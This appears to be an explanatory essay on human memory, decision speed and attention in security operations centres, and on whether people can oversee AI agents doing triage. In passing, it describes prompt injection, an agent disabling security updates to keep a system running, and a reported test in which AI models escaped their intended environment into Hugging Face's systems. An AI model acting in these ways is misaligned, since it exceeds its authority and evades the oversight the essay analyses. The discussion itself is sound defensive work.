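# Human cognitive limits and AI in security work: speed, data volume and oversight

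## What security analysts do and the argument for sharing the work with AI

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks and responds to them. Its analysts spend much of the day deciding whether recorded activity is an intrusion or something harmless that resembles one. Attack software can act within seconds, and a large organisation's systems record far more than a team can read, while human memory, attention and decision speed have not improved. Companies and governments have therefore begun giving some of the work to AI systems, usually on the condition that people supervise them. It is unclear whether people can do so, because AI is most useful where people are slow or overloaded.

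MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from a US not-for-profit research company, describes SOC arrangements ranging from a small college, where staff handle security alongside other duties, to a centre that serves a whole country. Analysts often work in tiers. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual division: tier 1 takes the first look at each case, tier 2 investigates, and tier 3 does forensic work and hunts for intruders that alarms have missed.

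### One suspicious login

Suppose an accountant signs in to the company's email from London at 9:00, and at 9:50 somebody signs in to the same account from Warsaw. The password is right both times. Each sign-in leaves a line in a log with the time, the account, the network address and a location estimated from that address. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, defines an event as any observable occurrence that involves computing assets, and its first example is login attempts. The share of events that are malicious, called the base rate, is normally very low.

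These lines go into a SIEM (security information and event management) platform, and no analyst reads them as they arrive. The platform gathers logs from across the network and compares them with rules and with a baseline of ordinary activity. Elastic, which sells such software, publishes a rule for Microsoft's login service called *Microsoft Entra ID Impossible Travel Sign-in*. It matches when one user has two successful sign-ins within 90 minutes, from places at least 500 km apart, at an implied speed of 800 km/h or more. It leaves out sign-ins that software makes in the background, because those often pass through data centres far from the user. London and Warsaw are about 1,450 km apart, and covering that distance in 50 minutes implies a speed of 1,740 km/h, so the rule matches. Elastic sets the rule to run every 30 minutes, so up to half an hour can pass before anyone could know about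 the second login. If the rule runs on the hour, the match comes at 10:00.

The thresholds are a compromise between missing attacks and flagging harmless activity. An intruder in Paris, some 340 km from London, would not trigger the rule, and neither would one who waited until the afternoon. Both would be false negatives, which are real attacks that raise no alarm. The rule can also flag an employee who switches on a VPN, a service that routes traffic through another location, because the employee seems to cross a continent in a minute. An alert about harmless activity is a false positive. Elastic's *Microsoft 365 Portal Logins from Impossible Travel Locations* (2024), a similar rule, lists VPNs and legitimate travel as likely causes of false positives. Microsoft's own detection, "atypical travel", also uses the user's past sign-in locations.

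The match produces an alert, an automated notice that some recorded activity may be an attack. Elastic rates this one as high severity, with a risk score of 73, and every match gets that score whether the account belongs to an intern or to the head of finance. Ndichu and colleagues distinguish detection, which generates alerts, from screening, which sorts them. The distinction matters for any claim about AI in a SOC, because a system that only screens alerts cannot find the intruder in Paris.

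A tier 1 analyst then opens the alert and begins triage, first deciding whether to close it, investigate it or pass it on. The investigation notes in Detection.FYI's *M365 Identity Login from Impossible Travel Location* start with finding out whether the user's login was legitimate. That can take a lot of clerical work. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reports on about fourteen months in the SOC of a large university, where two of the researchers worked shifts as tier 1 analysts. The tools there did not connect with one another, so the analyst was "the integration layer", copying addresses and names by hand from one system to the next and waiting for each answer. Judging the alert took a small part of the total time. Analysts also reached the same conclusion by different routes, some checking every outside address first and others starting from the machine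 inside the network.

The analyst looks up the Warsaw address, finds that it belongs to a hosting company, and phones the accountant, who is at a desk in London and has no VPN. The analyst now has an incident, which a legal definition quoted by Nelson and colleagues describes as an occurrence that actually or imminently jeopardises information or systems without lawful authority. The analyst escalates the case to tier 2. Escalation means passing a case to a more senior person, or from a machine to a person. Nelson and colleagues recommend ranking incidents by factors such as the importance of the system, the data at stake, how far the attacker has got and how hard recovery would be, rather than handling them in order of arrival.

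Tier 2 has to work out what the intruder did after 9:50. Breakout time is the time between the attacker's first access and the first move to another machine. If it is short, several computers may be compromised before the analyst finishes the telephone call. Dwell time is how long the attacker is inside the network before being detected. In this example it is ten minutes if the alert counts as detection, and longer if detection means that a person has understood what happened. Published figures can differ simply because they define detection differently.

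The team then contains the attack, which means stopping it from spreading. It disables the account and isolates any computers the intruder reached. If the diagnosis is wrong, this locks out somebody who was only doing their job. The organisation's leadership may have to decide on drastic measures such as shutting down a critical service. Sometimes a team delays containment to watch the intruder and learn more. Nelson and colleagues call that delay dangerous, because the attacker may use it to take over other systems. After containment, the team removes whatever the intruder left behind. During recovery, it sets new passwords, restores files from clean backups, checks that the restored systems are sound, and reports on what went wrong. This might take a day for a single email account, but it often takes weeks or months for serious incidents.

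### Scripts and agents

Software already did much of this work before AI agents. The SIEM found the two logins. Many SOCs also run a SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platform, which responds to suspicious activity by following predefined "playbooks", according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025). "Playbook" is an older term that can also mean written instructions for staff. A SOAR playbook for the accountant's alert might check whether the address is on a list of known bad addresses. If it is, the platform disables the account, opens a ticket and notifies the manager; otherwise, it puts the alert in the queue.

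A person wrote every branch of that playbook in advance, so it runs quickly and consistently, and anyone can read it to see why it took an action. But it has no branch for a case its author did not foresee. The same guidance warns that a badly configured SOAR can mistake ordinary behaviour for an incident and isolate legitimate users. *Agentic AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) points out that such platforms organise responses, but not the reasoning that precedes and justifies a response.

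An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, using software tools and acting on the results. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes an agent as an AI model connected to tools, outside data sources, a memory and some method of planning. The model is typically a large language model, a program that learns from very large amounts of text and can then read and write it. The designers give the system a goal without spelling out all the steps, and they intend it to run without continuous human intervention.

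The agent that Banstola and colleagues built shows how this works in practice. It alternates between reasoning about what it still needs to know and calling a tool to get it, until it has enough to write up the case. A typical investigation starts from an outside address and goes like this:

1. Check with reputation services whether the address is known to be malicious.
2. Search the SIEM for the internal address that communicated with it at the time.
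3. Look up which device held that internal address.
4. Look up who owns the device.

Each query depends on the answer to the one before. A script could make these four lookups in a fixed order, which may be enough for routine alerts, but an agent can also follow up on an unexpected answer. If the Warsaw address had belonged to a VPN provider, an agent could have searched for earlier logins through the same provider, even though nobody had programmed that step. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) makes the same distinction, describing agents as investigating step by step across tools while keeping track of what they have found.

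*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) describes one intermediate design, in which language models select some of the actions in a pipeline that people have otherwise laid down. A system's freedom to choose its next step is separate from its power to change things, so a ten-line script with permission to disable accounts can do more damage than an agent that can only read data. The university's agent could choose its lookups, but only from a fixed set of read-only functions, so a run that went wrong only wasted an investigation.

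Agents fail differently from scripts. When a script locks out the wrong person, somebody can find the faulty condition and correct it, but an agent can choose an action that nobody considered. In the joint guidance's example, an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible might disable security updates because they require restarts. An attacker can also use prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material the agent will read, such as an email.

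When an agent has the power to act, there are two common ways to keep a person involved. With a human in the loop, the agent waits for a person's approval before it acts. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The university's agent had less authority than either arrangement allows. It drafted a report, and an analyst closed the ticket and was responsible for the decision.

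### The argument and its weak point

The case for bringing AI into this work takes much the same form wherever it appears. Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers*, argue that attacks outrun analysts, that alerts overload them and that rigid playbooks adapt badly to new attacks. They propose to divide the work at five levels of autonomy, from fully manual to fully autonomous, with the human role changing at each level. Reduced to its premises, the argument is:

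1. Some attacks act faster than people can respond.
2. The data exceed what people can examine.
3. AI systems are much less limited in both respects.
4. AI systems make errors, some of them costly, that people can catch.

Therefore people and machines should share the work, with people overseeing.

Governments have accepted versions of the argument for sharing security work with AI. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) wrote that agentic AI could become a "powerful force multiplier" for defenders, and recommended human approval for high-impact actions. It was responding to a test by OpenAI in which AI models had got out of their intended environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which gave the agency reason to stress both points. The joint guidance from May 2026 was more cautious and advised limiting agents to low-risk, non-sensitive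 tasks.

The first two premises alone do not favour AI agents, because a script is also fast and a SIEM also processes more data than any team can. Agents have an advantage because triage and investigation call for judgement in more kinds of case than anyone can script. Premise 3 may seem to be only about speed and stamina, but it also has to mean that the AI's judgement is good enough to be worth having at that speed. Without premise 4, the other three would support removing people altogether.

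Premise 4 contains two claims, that AI systems make errors and that people can catch them. Premises 1 and 2 make the second claim difficult to defend. If people are too slow to respond to an attack, they are probably too slow to stop a mistaken response that has to be equally fast. They also cannot check everything the machine examined if they cannot examine all the data. The worst error may well be closing a real intrusion as harmless, and nobody looks at those cases again.

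The accountant's login shows the problem with speed. Say that an agent concludes at 10:01 that the account is stolen. With a human in the loop, it asks for approval, and the analyst on duty is busy with something else until 10:25. The total delay is

detection + machine investigation + waiting for a person + the person's decision

and a faster agent shortens only the second term. With a human on the loop, the agent disables the account at 10:01. If it was wrong, the accountant is already locked out, and the supervisor can undo the mistake but not prevent it. For an email account that is probably acceptable. It might not be for the computers that run a hospital ward.

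The volume of alerts also makes an AI agent's work hard to check. In a hypothetical case where an agent closes 2,000 alerts a day and a careful check of each takes five minutes, checking them all would take about 167 hours, or the full shifts of about 21 analysts. One analyst could carefully check fewer than 5% of them in a shift, or spend about 14 seconds on each. Banstola and colleagues write that automation defeats its purpose if verifying the agent's work takes more effort than doing it by hand.

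Supervising an agent also demands attention. People watching for rare signals detect fewer of them as time passes, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement, and a supervisor watching for an agent's occasional mistakes is doing the same kind of task. Alert fatigue occurs when people pay less attention to alerts after long exposure to many that are mostly false, and a stream of approval requests could plausibly have the same effect. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately. A reliable agent may make this bias worse, because the supervisor learns that checking rarely finds a mistake.

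The four premises would conflict only if supervising a machine required the same speed and coverage as doing its work. It may not, because a finished case can be quicker to check than to assemble, some actions are easy to reverse, and people can set limits beforehand instead of judging every case. Whether any of this holds depends on the task. Sending people only the cases that the agent marks as doubtful cuts the volume, but then nobody checks the cases where the agent is confident and wrong.

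## Human memory, decision speed and attention

A person's ability to do an analyst's work, or to check a machine that does it, depends partly on how much they can hold in mind, how fast they can make choices and how long they can stay attentive. Psychologists have measured these capacities since the 1940s, mostly with volunteers doing simple tasks in laboratories. The results are fairly solid for those tasks, but a SOC differs from a laboratory in important ways. The most obvious is that analysts can write things down.

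### Working memory

Working memory is the small store of information that a person keeps available while thinking, such as a network address they have read on one screen and are about to type into another. In *The Magical Number Seven* (1956), the psychologist George Miller reviewed experiments showing that, for many kinds of material, people can repeat back about seven items after a single presentation. Miller had expected the limit to be an amount of information, measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A decimal digit carries about 3.3 bits, so seven digits carry about 23 bits. A word drawn at random from a list of 1,000 carries about 10 bits, so a 23-bit limit would allow only two or three such words.

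In an experiment by Hayes, people heard lists read aloud at one item per second, and the number of items they could repeat fell only from about nine for binary digits (0s and 1s) to about five for words. The psychologist George Miller concluded that people can hold a roughly constant number of chunks, which are groups of items they have learned to treat as units, almost regardless of how much each chunk contains. A beginner in Morse code hears every dot and dash separately, but with practice hears letters and then whole words. Another psychologist, Sidney Smith, practiced renaming groups of binary digits, so that 101 became 5, and eventually could repeat about 40 digits without a mistake.

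Short-term memory probably holds fewer than seven items, because people can recall more by rehearsing a list under their breath and grouping items. Nelson Cowan's *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001) reviews experiments that prevent both and arrives at an average of about four chunks. The sequence 911 007 101 123, an example from *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity*, has twelve digits but only four chunks for a reader who recognises the groups. The limit also varies with the material, from four or five for colours to one or two for drawings of shaded cubes. Researchers still disagree about how to define and measure it, as *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* notes, so four is better treated as a rough figure than as a constant.

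An analyst can reach that limit on a fairly ordinary case, such as an intrusion that unfolds over ten days. On Monday, somebody in purchasing opens an email attachment. On Wednesday, that person's laptop gets a new scheduled task, which starts a program automatically. The following Tuesday, an administrator's account signs in to a file server at 3 a.m., and a day later the server sends four gigabytes to an address abroad. None of these events is remarkable alone, and each appears in a different tool: the email filter, the software that monitors laptops, the login records and the network monitor. Each event has an account, a machine, a time and an address, so the analyst must keep track of sixteen facts while moving between four screens.

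In laboratory experiments reported in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan (2026) showed people up to four sets of up to three items, each set of a different type, and asked them to recall everything in order. The first set always had three items, but people recalled it less well the more items followed. When pauses separated the sets, people seemed to bundle each set into a chunk, and they recalled more than one item from the other sets for every item they lost from the first. Without the pauses, they gained only about 0.44 of an item for each one lost. In a later experiment with 60 participants, the researchers mixed the sets, so that a shape might appear between two colours, and people recalled the items less well than when the sets stayed together. Alerts from a slow intrusion are similarly mixed with unrelated alerts.

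People under load also lose track of which facts belong together. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, asked people to remember lists of words and tested them on one word at a time. Longer lists produced more errors, but the wrong answers were mostly other words from the same list, so people had remembered the words but confused their positions. An analyst making the same kind of error would remember the administrator's account and the file server but attach the 3 a.m. login to the wrong machine.

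Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, describe nearly the same problem, in which an overloaded operator never connects a slow sequence of medium-severity alerts across several parts of a network. Their concept paper is about submarine crews, and the case is an illustration rather than a measured result, but it fits the memory experiments.

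Experience helps, mainly by making the chunks larger. The best evidence comes from chess. In the 1940s Adriaan de Groot showed players a position from a real game for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it, and masters did far better than weaker players. When Chase and Simon later repeated the test with the pieces placed at random, the masters' advantage almost disappeared. *Biological evolution and human cognition are analogous information processing systems* slightly overstates this result by saying that the advantage disappeared completely. In *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, Sala and Gobet (2016) combined studies from several fields and found that experts keep some advantage even on shuffled material, probably because a few familiar patterns appear by chance.

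Gong, Ericsson and Moxley (2015), in *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill*, compared 25 rated players with 25 people who could not correctly say how a knight or a pawn moves. When recalling real positions, the two groups differed in nearly every property of their chunks, and the largest chunk tended to be bigger for stronger rated players.

An experienced analyst may therefore recognise the attachment, the scheduled task and the 3 a.m. login as a familiar pattern, an intruder working towards valuable files, and look for the data transfer before any alert about it appears. The expert's advantage over a newcomer, who sees sixteen separate facts, depends on the intrusion resembling earlier ones. An attacker who uses an unusual method or order of steps gives the expert something closer to a shuffled chessboard. Applying the chess findings to security work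 is an extrapolation, because those studies measured recall, not the discovery of anything hidden.

### Decision speed

In 1952 William Hick had people press the key that matched whichever of two to ten lamps had just lit. They took longer when there were more lamps, but each extra lamp added less time than the one before. Ray Hyman repeated the work a year later, measured the choices in bits, and found that reaction time rises in a straight line with the amount of information. For equally likely options the result, now called the Hick-Hyman law, is

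RT = a + b log2(n + 1)

where RT is the reaction time, n is the number of options, a is the time for seeing the signal and moving the finger, and b is the extra time per bit. The "+ 1" allows for the person's uncertainty about whether any signal will come at all.

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put the rate in these experiments at about 5 bits per second, which makes b about 0.2 seconds. If a is also 0.2 seconds, a person responds in 0.2 + 0.2 × log2(2) = 0.4 seconds with one option, 0.6 seconds with three, and 0.8 seconds with seven.

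Hick's law predicts that an analyst choosing among four buttons (close, investigate, escalate and isolate the computer) would take about 0.66 seconds. Removing two of the buttons would save about 0.15 seconds, which is negligible in a SOC because triage takes minutes. Analysts spend almost all of that time finding out which button is right, whereas participants in Hick's experiment could tell the right response from the lamp at once. The law therefore gives a lower bound on the time for a drilled response to an unmistakable signal, but it is a poor guide to how long an investigation takes.

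People also make such decisions one at a time, which is a more serious constraint. When two tasks compete, the second has to wait, a delay called the psychological refractory period. Zheng and Meister point out that even chess grandmasters examine lines of play one by one, though they would gain a great deal from examining several at once. The eye and ear handle thousands of signals in parallel, but an analyst with ten urgent alerts has to work through them in sequence. Adding analysts can shorten the queue, but it doesn't make any single decision faster.

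Zheng and Meister also give a much broader estimate, that human behaviour as a whole carries about 10 bits per second. Their simplest case is a fast typist who copies 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, hence 10 bits per second. They then apply the same reasoning to other activities:

| Activity | Bits per second |
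|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Choosing a response to a lamp | about 5 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |

The senses, by comparison, take in roughly a billion bits per second, so only about one bit in a hundred million affects what a person does.

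Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would make the rate vastly higher. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes a published comment in which Sauerbrei and a colleague argued that this control of movement involves most of the neurons in the central nervous system. But Sauerbrei called the argument behind the estimate "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. Triage is a conscious task, so the objection makes little difference to it.

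The estimate also changes with the method, which matters more for a SOC. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) measured conversational English at 13 bits per second instead of 39, because its method accounted for how well a listener can predict each word from the preceding ones. The rate may vary even within one method. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, found that it rose with the difficulty of the task. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, estimated only 3 to 4 bits per second for cognitive control, the process that selects which information gets priority. These differences hardly affect the hundred-million-fold gap that Zheng and Meister want to explain, but they would matter a great deal to someone planning a shift.

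The estimate cannot be converted into alerts per hour because it counts only the distinctions that change the outcome of a task. In typing, for example, the choice of key counts but how hard it is pressed does not (*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, 2026). By that standard, a decision to close or escalate an alert is worth at most one bit, and an analyst working at 10 bits per second would triage ten alerts every second. That rate is absurd because the calculation leaves out the reading an analyst must do before deciding.

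At a reading speed of 28 to 45 characters per second, a 200-character log line takes about four to seven seconds, so a person reading for eight hours without a break would get through roughly 4,000 to 6,500 lines. Log lines are less predictable than prose, so reading them carefully is probably slower. Analysts do skim, but they take in less when they do.

### Attention

During the Second World War, British radar operators on anti-submarine patrol seemed to miss more contacts as a watch went on, so Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of the job. Volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank clock face, one small step per second, and had to press a key when it occasionally jumped twice the usual distance. Mackworth reported in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) that they missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and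 more than a quarter in each half-hour after that, although the jumps were no harder to see. This decline is called the vigilance decrement. Most of it came early, so a shift would have to be very short to avoid it.

In *Cyber Vigilance* (2014), Sawyer, Finomore and colleagues gave volunteers a simulated network-defence task in which they watched for rare signs of an attack. The volunteers detected fewer of these signs as the session went on.

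People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they haven't been watching for long. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled baggage X-rays. People missed about 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and about 30% when only 1% did. When tools were rare, people tended to stop looking sooner because looking longer had rarely turned anything up.

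Some of this is sensible. Suppose that p is the base rate of attacks among the cases. A person who wants to keep the total cost of errors down should call a case an attack only when

P(evidence | attack) / P(evidence | harmless) > (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

The left-hand side is how many times more likely the evidence would be if the case were an attack than if it were not. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, the threshold is 1 when half the cases are attacks and 99 when 1% are, so the person is right to dismiss weak evidence of something rare. In security, a missed intrusion usually does far more harm than a wasted investigation. If it does 99 times as much, the threshold at a 1% base rate is 1 again. But analysts see every day how rare attacks are and hardly ever see the harm a miss does, so they are more likely to dismiss too much than too little.

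Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, tested the low-prevalence effect on email. Participants in a simulated clerical job involving sensitive personal information handled 300 email interactions, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks at the 1% rate were significantly more likely to succeed, and accuracy fell along a logarithmic curve as attacks became rarer. At 1%, each person faced only about three attacks, so the result holds for the group but is weak evidence about any individual. The participants also had other work to do, so they were more like an accountant reading email than an analyst looking for intrusions.

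Sawyer and Hancock conclude that the more attacks automation removes, the more likely people are to miss the ones that remain. They call this the prevalence paradox. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 messages include 500 attacks, and people miss 10% of them, so 50 succeed. A filter then removes 400 of the attacks, leaving 100 among 9,600 messages, or about 1%. If people still missed 10%, only 10 attacks would succeed, but if their miss rate rose to 30%, 30 would. The filter would still be worth having, but it would reduce successful attacks by 20 rather than the 40 expected if the miss rate had not changed.

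### Acute stress

A serious incident tends to tighten these limits just as the work gets harder. Conklin and colleagues summarise earlier research as showing that acute stress impairs working memory, judgement and the ability to change approach, and narrows attention to whatever seems most central, an effect known as attentional tunnelling. Moderate stress can improve performance, but overwhelming stress harms it.

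With a smaller working memory, the analyst in the ten-day intrusion loses track of the connection between the laptop and the file server sooner. Tunnelling might keep the analyst looking at a server that is already encrypted while an alert about the backups goes unread. In decision-making, stress reportedly impairs judgement and flexibility but not simple reaction time, so a stressed analyst may choose as quickly as ever but keep to a first explanation when the evidence no longer supports it.

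Conklin and colleagues also write that thinking collapses, rather than just slows down, when the limit of working memory is exceeded. That may be true of extreme overload, but with Oberauer's word lists, errors increased as the list got longer, which suggests a more gradual effect.

Their main example is a submarine technician who manages weapons and sonar data and, under their proposal, would also watch a security display for a network of nearly a thousand nodes. The technician is busiest in shallow, crowded waters, which is also where an intrusion would do the most damage. They suggest estimating the technician's workload from data the vessel already records, such as its depth and the number of nearby contacts, and holding back low-value alerts when the load is high. They have not yet tested their hypothesis that these data predict when the technician will review alerts less well. Most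 SOCs are calmer than a submarine, but a major incident there also raises both stress and the number of alerts.

### What changes in a working SOC

Analysts can take notes, look things up and ask colleagues, which laboratory participants usually may not do, and this makes the biggest difference to memory. Case notes can hold any number of accounts and addresses, and a timeline links each one to the right machine. Software can also group events that share an account or a computer, which provides something like the separation between sets that helped people in the experiments by Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan.

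However, notes only help with facts that somebody thought worth writing down. The attachment looked ordinary on the first Monday of the ten-day intrusion. A search can find it nine days later, but only if the analyst suspects a connection and looks for it. Grouping software has a similar gap. If no log records that the administrator's account was used from the infected laptop, the software has nothing to link the first two events to the last two, and somebody has to guess that they belong together. Tools can therefore take over most of the work of storing facts, but less of the work of noticing connections. A person also has to hold the competing explanations in mind long enough to compare them, and a longer timeline does not increase that capacity.

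Tools can speed up a decision by gathering the information for it, as the university's agent did with its lookups. This may save minutes, whereas a better arrangement of buttons saves a fraction of a second. A team can also make some decisions in advance, as with a playbook that isolates any computer showing a known sign of ransomware. A case that needs fresh judgement still takes up one person's attention until they decide. Consulting a colleague may well improve the answer, but it adds the colleague's time and any wait until they are free.

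The vigilance decrement matters more for somebody watching a live display, or watching an automated system act, than for somebody working through a queue. Mackworth's observers had to notice the pointer's jump when it happened, whereas an alert stays in the queue until somebody opens it. An analyst can take a break without losing the alert, although the attack continues in the meantime.

The low-prevalence effect probably transfers better, because it appeared in searches where people could look for as long as they liked. Most of the alerts analysts see are false, which encourages the effect, and alert fatigue may add to it. Rest does not remove the cause, which is the rarity of attacks. Having software do the watching removes human lapses from that part of the job, but the person who checks the software must then look for its mistakes, which may be even rarer than attacks.

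One partial remedy is to deliberately make targets more common. Airports do this by projecting images of fictional weapons onto their staff's X-ray screens. If a SOC's queue holds 400 alerts, of which 4 are real attacks, adding 20 realistic test attacks raises the share worth catching from 1% to nearly 6%. The team can also measure how many test attacks it misses, which it cannot do with real attacks because nobody knows about the ones that got through. However, analysts have 20 more alerts to investigate, and the test attacks must be good enough that analysts cannot learn to recognise them. Conklin and colleagues propose a related safeguard for automated triage, in which the system periodically makes the operator review cases it would otherwise handle alone.

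## Speed: attacks against human response times

Triage usually takes minutes, and whether that is quick enough depends on how fast attackers move. Published figures for attacker speed range from 22 seconds to 14 days, mainly because the companies that produce them start and end their measurements at different events and count different attacks. These companies also sell defences or incident response, and outsiders cannot inspect most of their data.

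### Breakout time

The best-known clock is breakout time, from first access to the first move to another machine. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026), from a US company that sells security software, gives these averages:

| Year | Average breakout time (minutes) | Change on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 98 | |
| 2022 | 84 | −14% |
| 2023 | 62 | −26% |
| 2024 | 48 | −23% |
| 2025 | 29 | −40% |

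CrowdStrike calls the last change a 65% increase in speed, or a 40% fall in breakout time. The fastest breakout in 2025 took 27 seconds, down from the previous record of 51 seconds, according to CyberScoop's *CrowdStrike says attackers are moving through networks in under 30 minutes* (2026).

These figures cover attackers who want money and leave out state espionage. They also seem to describe mostly attacks carried out by people. CrowdStrike reports that attackers increasingly work directly inside a victim's systems, using real passwords and ordinary administrative tools, and that 82% of its detections in 2025 involved no malware. George Kurtz, the company's chief executive, said at its 2026 conference that it had been wrong to call 27 seconds machine speed, and described it as "human speed with better tools" (CRN, *George Kurtz’s 5 Boldest AI Statements At CrowdStrike Fal.Con 2026*, 2026).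 EY's *5 steps to match ai cyber defense with agentic threat* mistakenly gives 27 seconds as the time an AI attack needs to breach an organisation's defences. The 27 seconds are counted from when the attacker gets inside, and Kurtz credits the record to people.

An average can also mislead. If nine intruders broke out after 5 minutes and a tenth after 245, the average would be 29 minutes, and a team that always responded within 20 minutes would be too late nine times out of ten.

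Some attackers never leave the first machine, so they have no breakout time at all. CrowdStrike describes an intrusion at a US law firm by a group it calls CHATTY SPIDER, which steals files from the first computer and the shared folders it can reach. In minutes and seconds, it went like this:

- 0:00: an employee, whom the attacker has deceived, grants remote access to a workstation.
- 2:24: the attacker downloads a file-transfer program.
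- 2:44: the attacker runs it, and the firewall blocks the connection.
- 2:54: the attacker opens Google Drive instead.
- 3:16: the attacker starts going through files.
- 4:03: the attacker starts moving data to Google Drive, and keeps at it until 1:25:45.

Hardly any team could have stepped in before 4:03, but the attempted theft went on for another 82 minutes, and CrowdStrike's threat hunters detected it before it was complete. Cutting the connection after 20 minutes would have saved some of the files. Missing the first deadline usually makes an intrusion worse, but a later response can still limit the damage.

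### Hand-off time and dwell time

Some criminals specialise in getting into networks and then pass the access to another group, often one that deploys ransomware. The median time from first access to hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026). Kutscher works for Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, whose staff spent over 500,000 hours on investigations in 2025.

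The time fell by a factor of about 1,300, which is far too much to come from criminals doing the same job faster. Kutscher attributes the drop to the first group increasingly installing the second group's preferred malware, or a hidden connection for it, during the original infection. Much of the 22 seconds is therefore probably the time one piece of software takes to install another.

The figure also covers few cases. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that hand-offs appeared in 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 4% in 2022. In one of them, the second group began hands-on activity about 70 minutes after the infection, then destroyed the backups and deployed ransomware. An analyst who took the first alert seriously and isolated the infected machine within an hour would have acted before the second group did. Kutscher therefore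 advises teams to treat routine malware alerts as high priority.

Mandiant's global median dwell time, the time from first access to detection, rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who take IT jobs under false identities. Organisations that found the intruder themselves took about nine days, while those alerted by an outsider took 25.

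The figures of 14 days and 29 minutes are compatible because they describe different sets of attacks, and because an intruder can reach a second machine in half an hour and then stay for weeks. Help Net Security attributes most of the rise in dwell time to long-term espionage and the North Korean IT workers. More intrusions also went undiscovered for between a week and six months. Mandiant attributes this to groups that use only the tools already on the network, imitate administrators and remove their traces. Some intruders hide in routers and similar devices that cannot run ordinary monitoring software. Kutscher writes that BRICKSTORM, a program attackers plant on such devices, has gone unnoticed for nearly 400 days. Many organisations keep logs for only 90 days, so by then they have no record of how the attacker got in.

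Faster triage barely helps against these intruders. Saving half an hour on an alert shortens a 14-day intrusion by about 0.15%, and only when the intrusion triggers an alert.

### A time budget for one alert

For the faster attacks, it helps to divide the response into stages. Suppose that an attacker takes control of an employee's laptop, and software on the laptop notices. Every value below is an assumption, chosen to be plausible for a moderately busy team:

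| Stage | What happens | Assumed minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Software records the activity and raises an alert | 2 |
| Queue | The alert waits for a free analyst | 12 |
| Look-ups | The analyst collects facts from other tools | 6 |
| Reading | The analyst works out what the facts mean | 4 |
| Decision | The analyst chooses a response | 1 |
| Permission | The analyst waits for a manager to agree | 10 |
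| Action | Software isolates the laptop | 1 |
| **Total** | | **36** |

The attacker breaks out in 29 minutes, but the team takes 36 to finish responding. Reading and deciding take 5 of those 36 minutes (14%), while waiting in the queue and for permission takes 22 (61%). Even if the analyst could read and decide instantly, the team would need 31 minutes and still be too late. Removing the need for permission would cut the total to 26 minutes, so the team would finish three minutes before the breakout.

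Detection can easily take longer than two minutes. The impossible-travel rule that caught the accountant's second login runs every half-hour, so an event waits 15 minutes for it on average. With that delay the total would be 49 minutes.

However, this way of dividing the time understates the cost of slow human work, because slow work is also what makes the queue long. If alerts arrive at random, one analyst takes them in order and handling times vary a lot, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait as

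wait = h × u / (1 − u)

where h is the average handling time and u is the share of the time that the analyst is busy. Look-ups, reading and decision make h = 11 minutes, so the 12-minute wait in the table corresponds to an analyst who is busy about 52% of the time. At 80% the wait is 44 minutes, and at 90% it is 99.

Now suppose a tool halves the handling time for the analyst who was busy 80% of the time. The same alerts take up only 40% of the analyst's time, and the wait falls from 44 minutes to under 4. The whole response falls from 68 minutes to about 22, although the tool saves only five and a half minutes of work per alert. This is a good argument for giving analysts AI help with look-ups, which does not require the AI to act on its own. The argument applies mainly to busy teams, since a team with no queue saves only the five and a half minutes.

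An agent that picks up each alert at once and investigates it in a minute would shorten the response further. With the same 10-minute wait for permission, the response would take 2 + 1 + 10 + 1 = 14 minutes, and the wait would make up 71% of that time.

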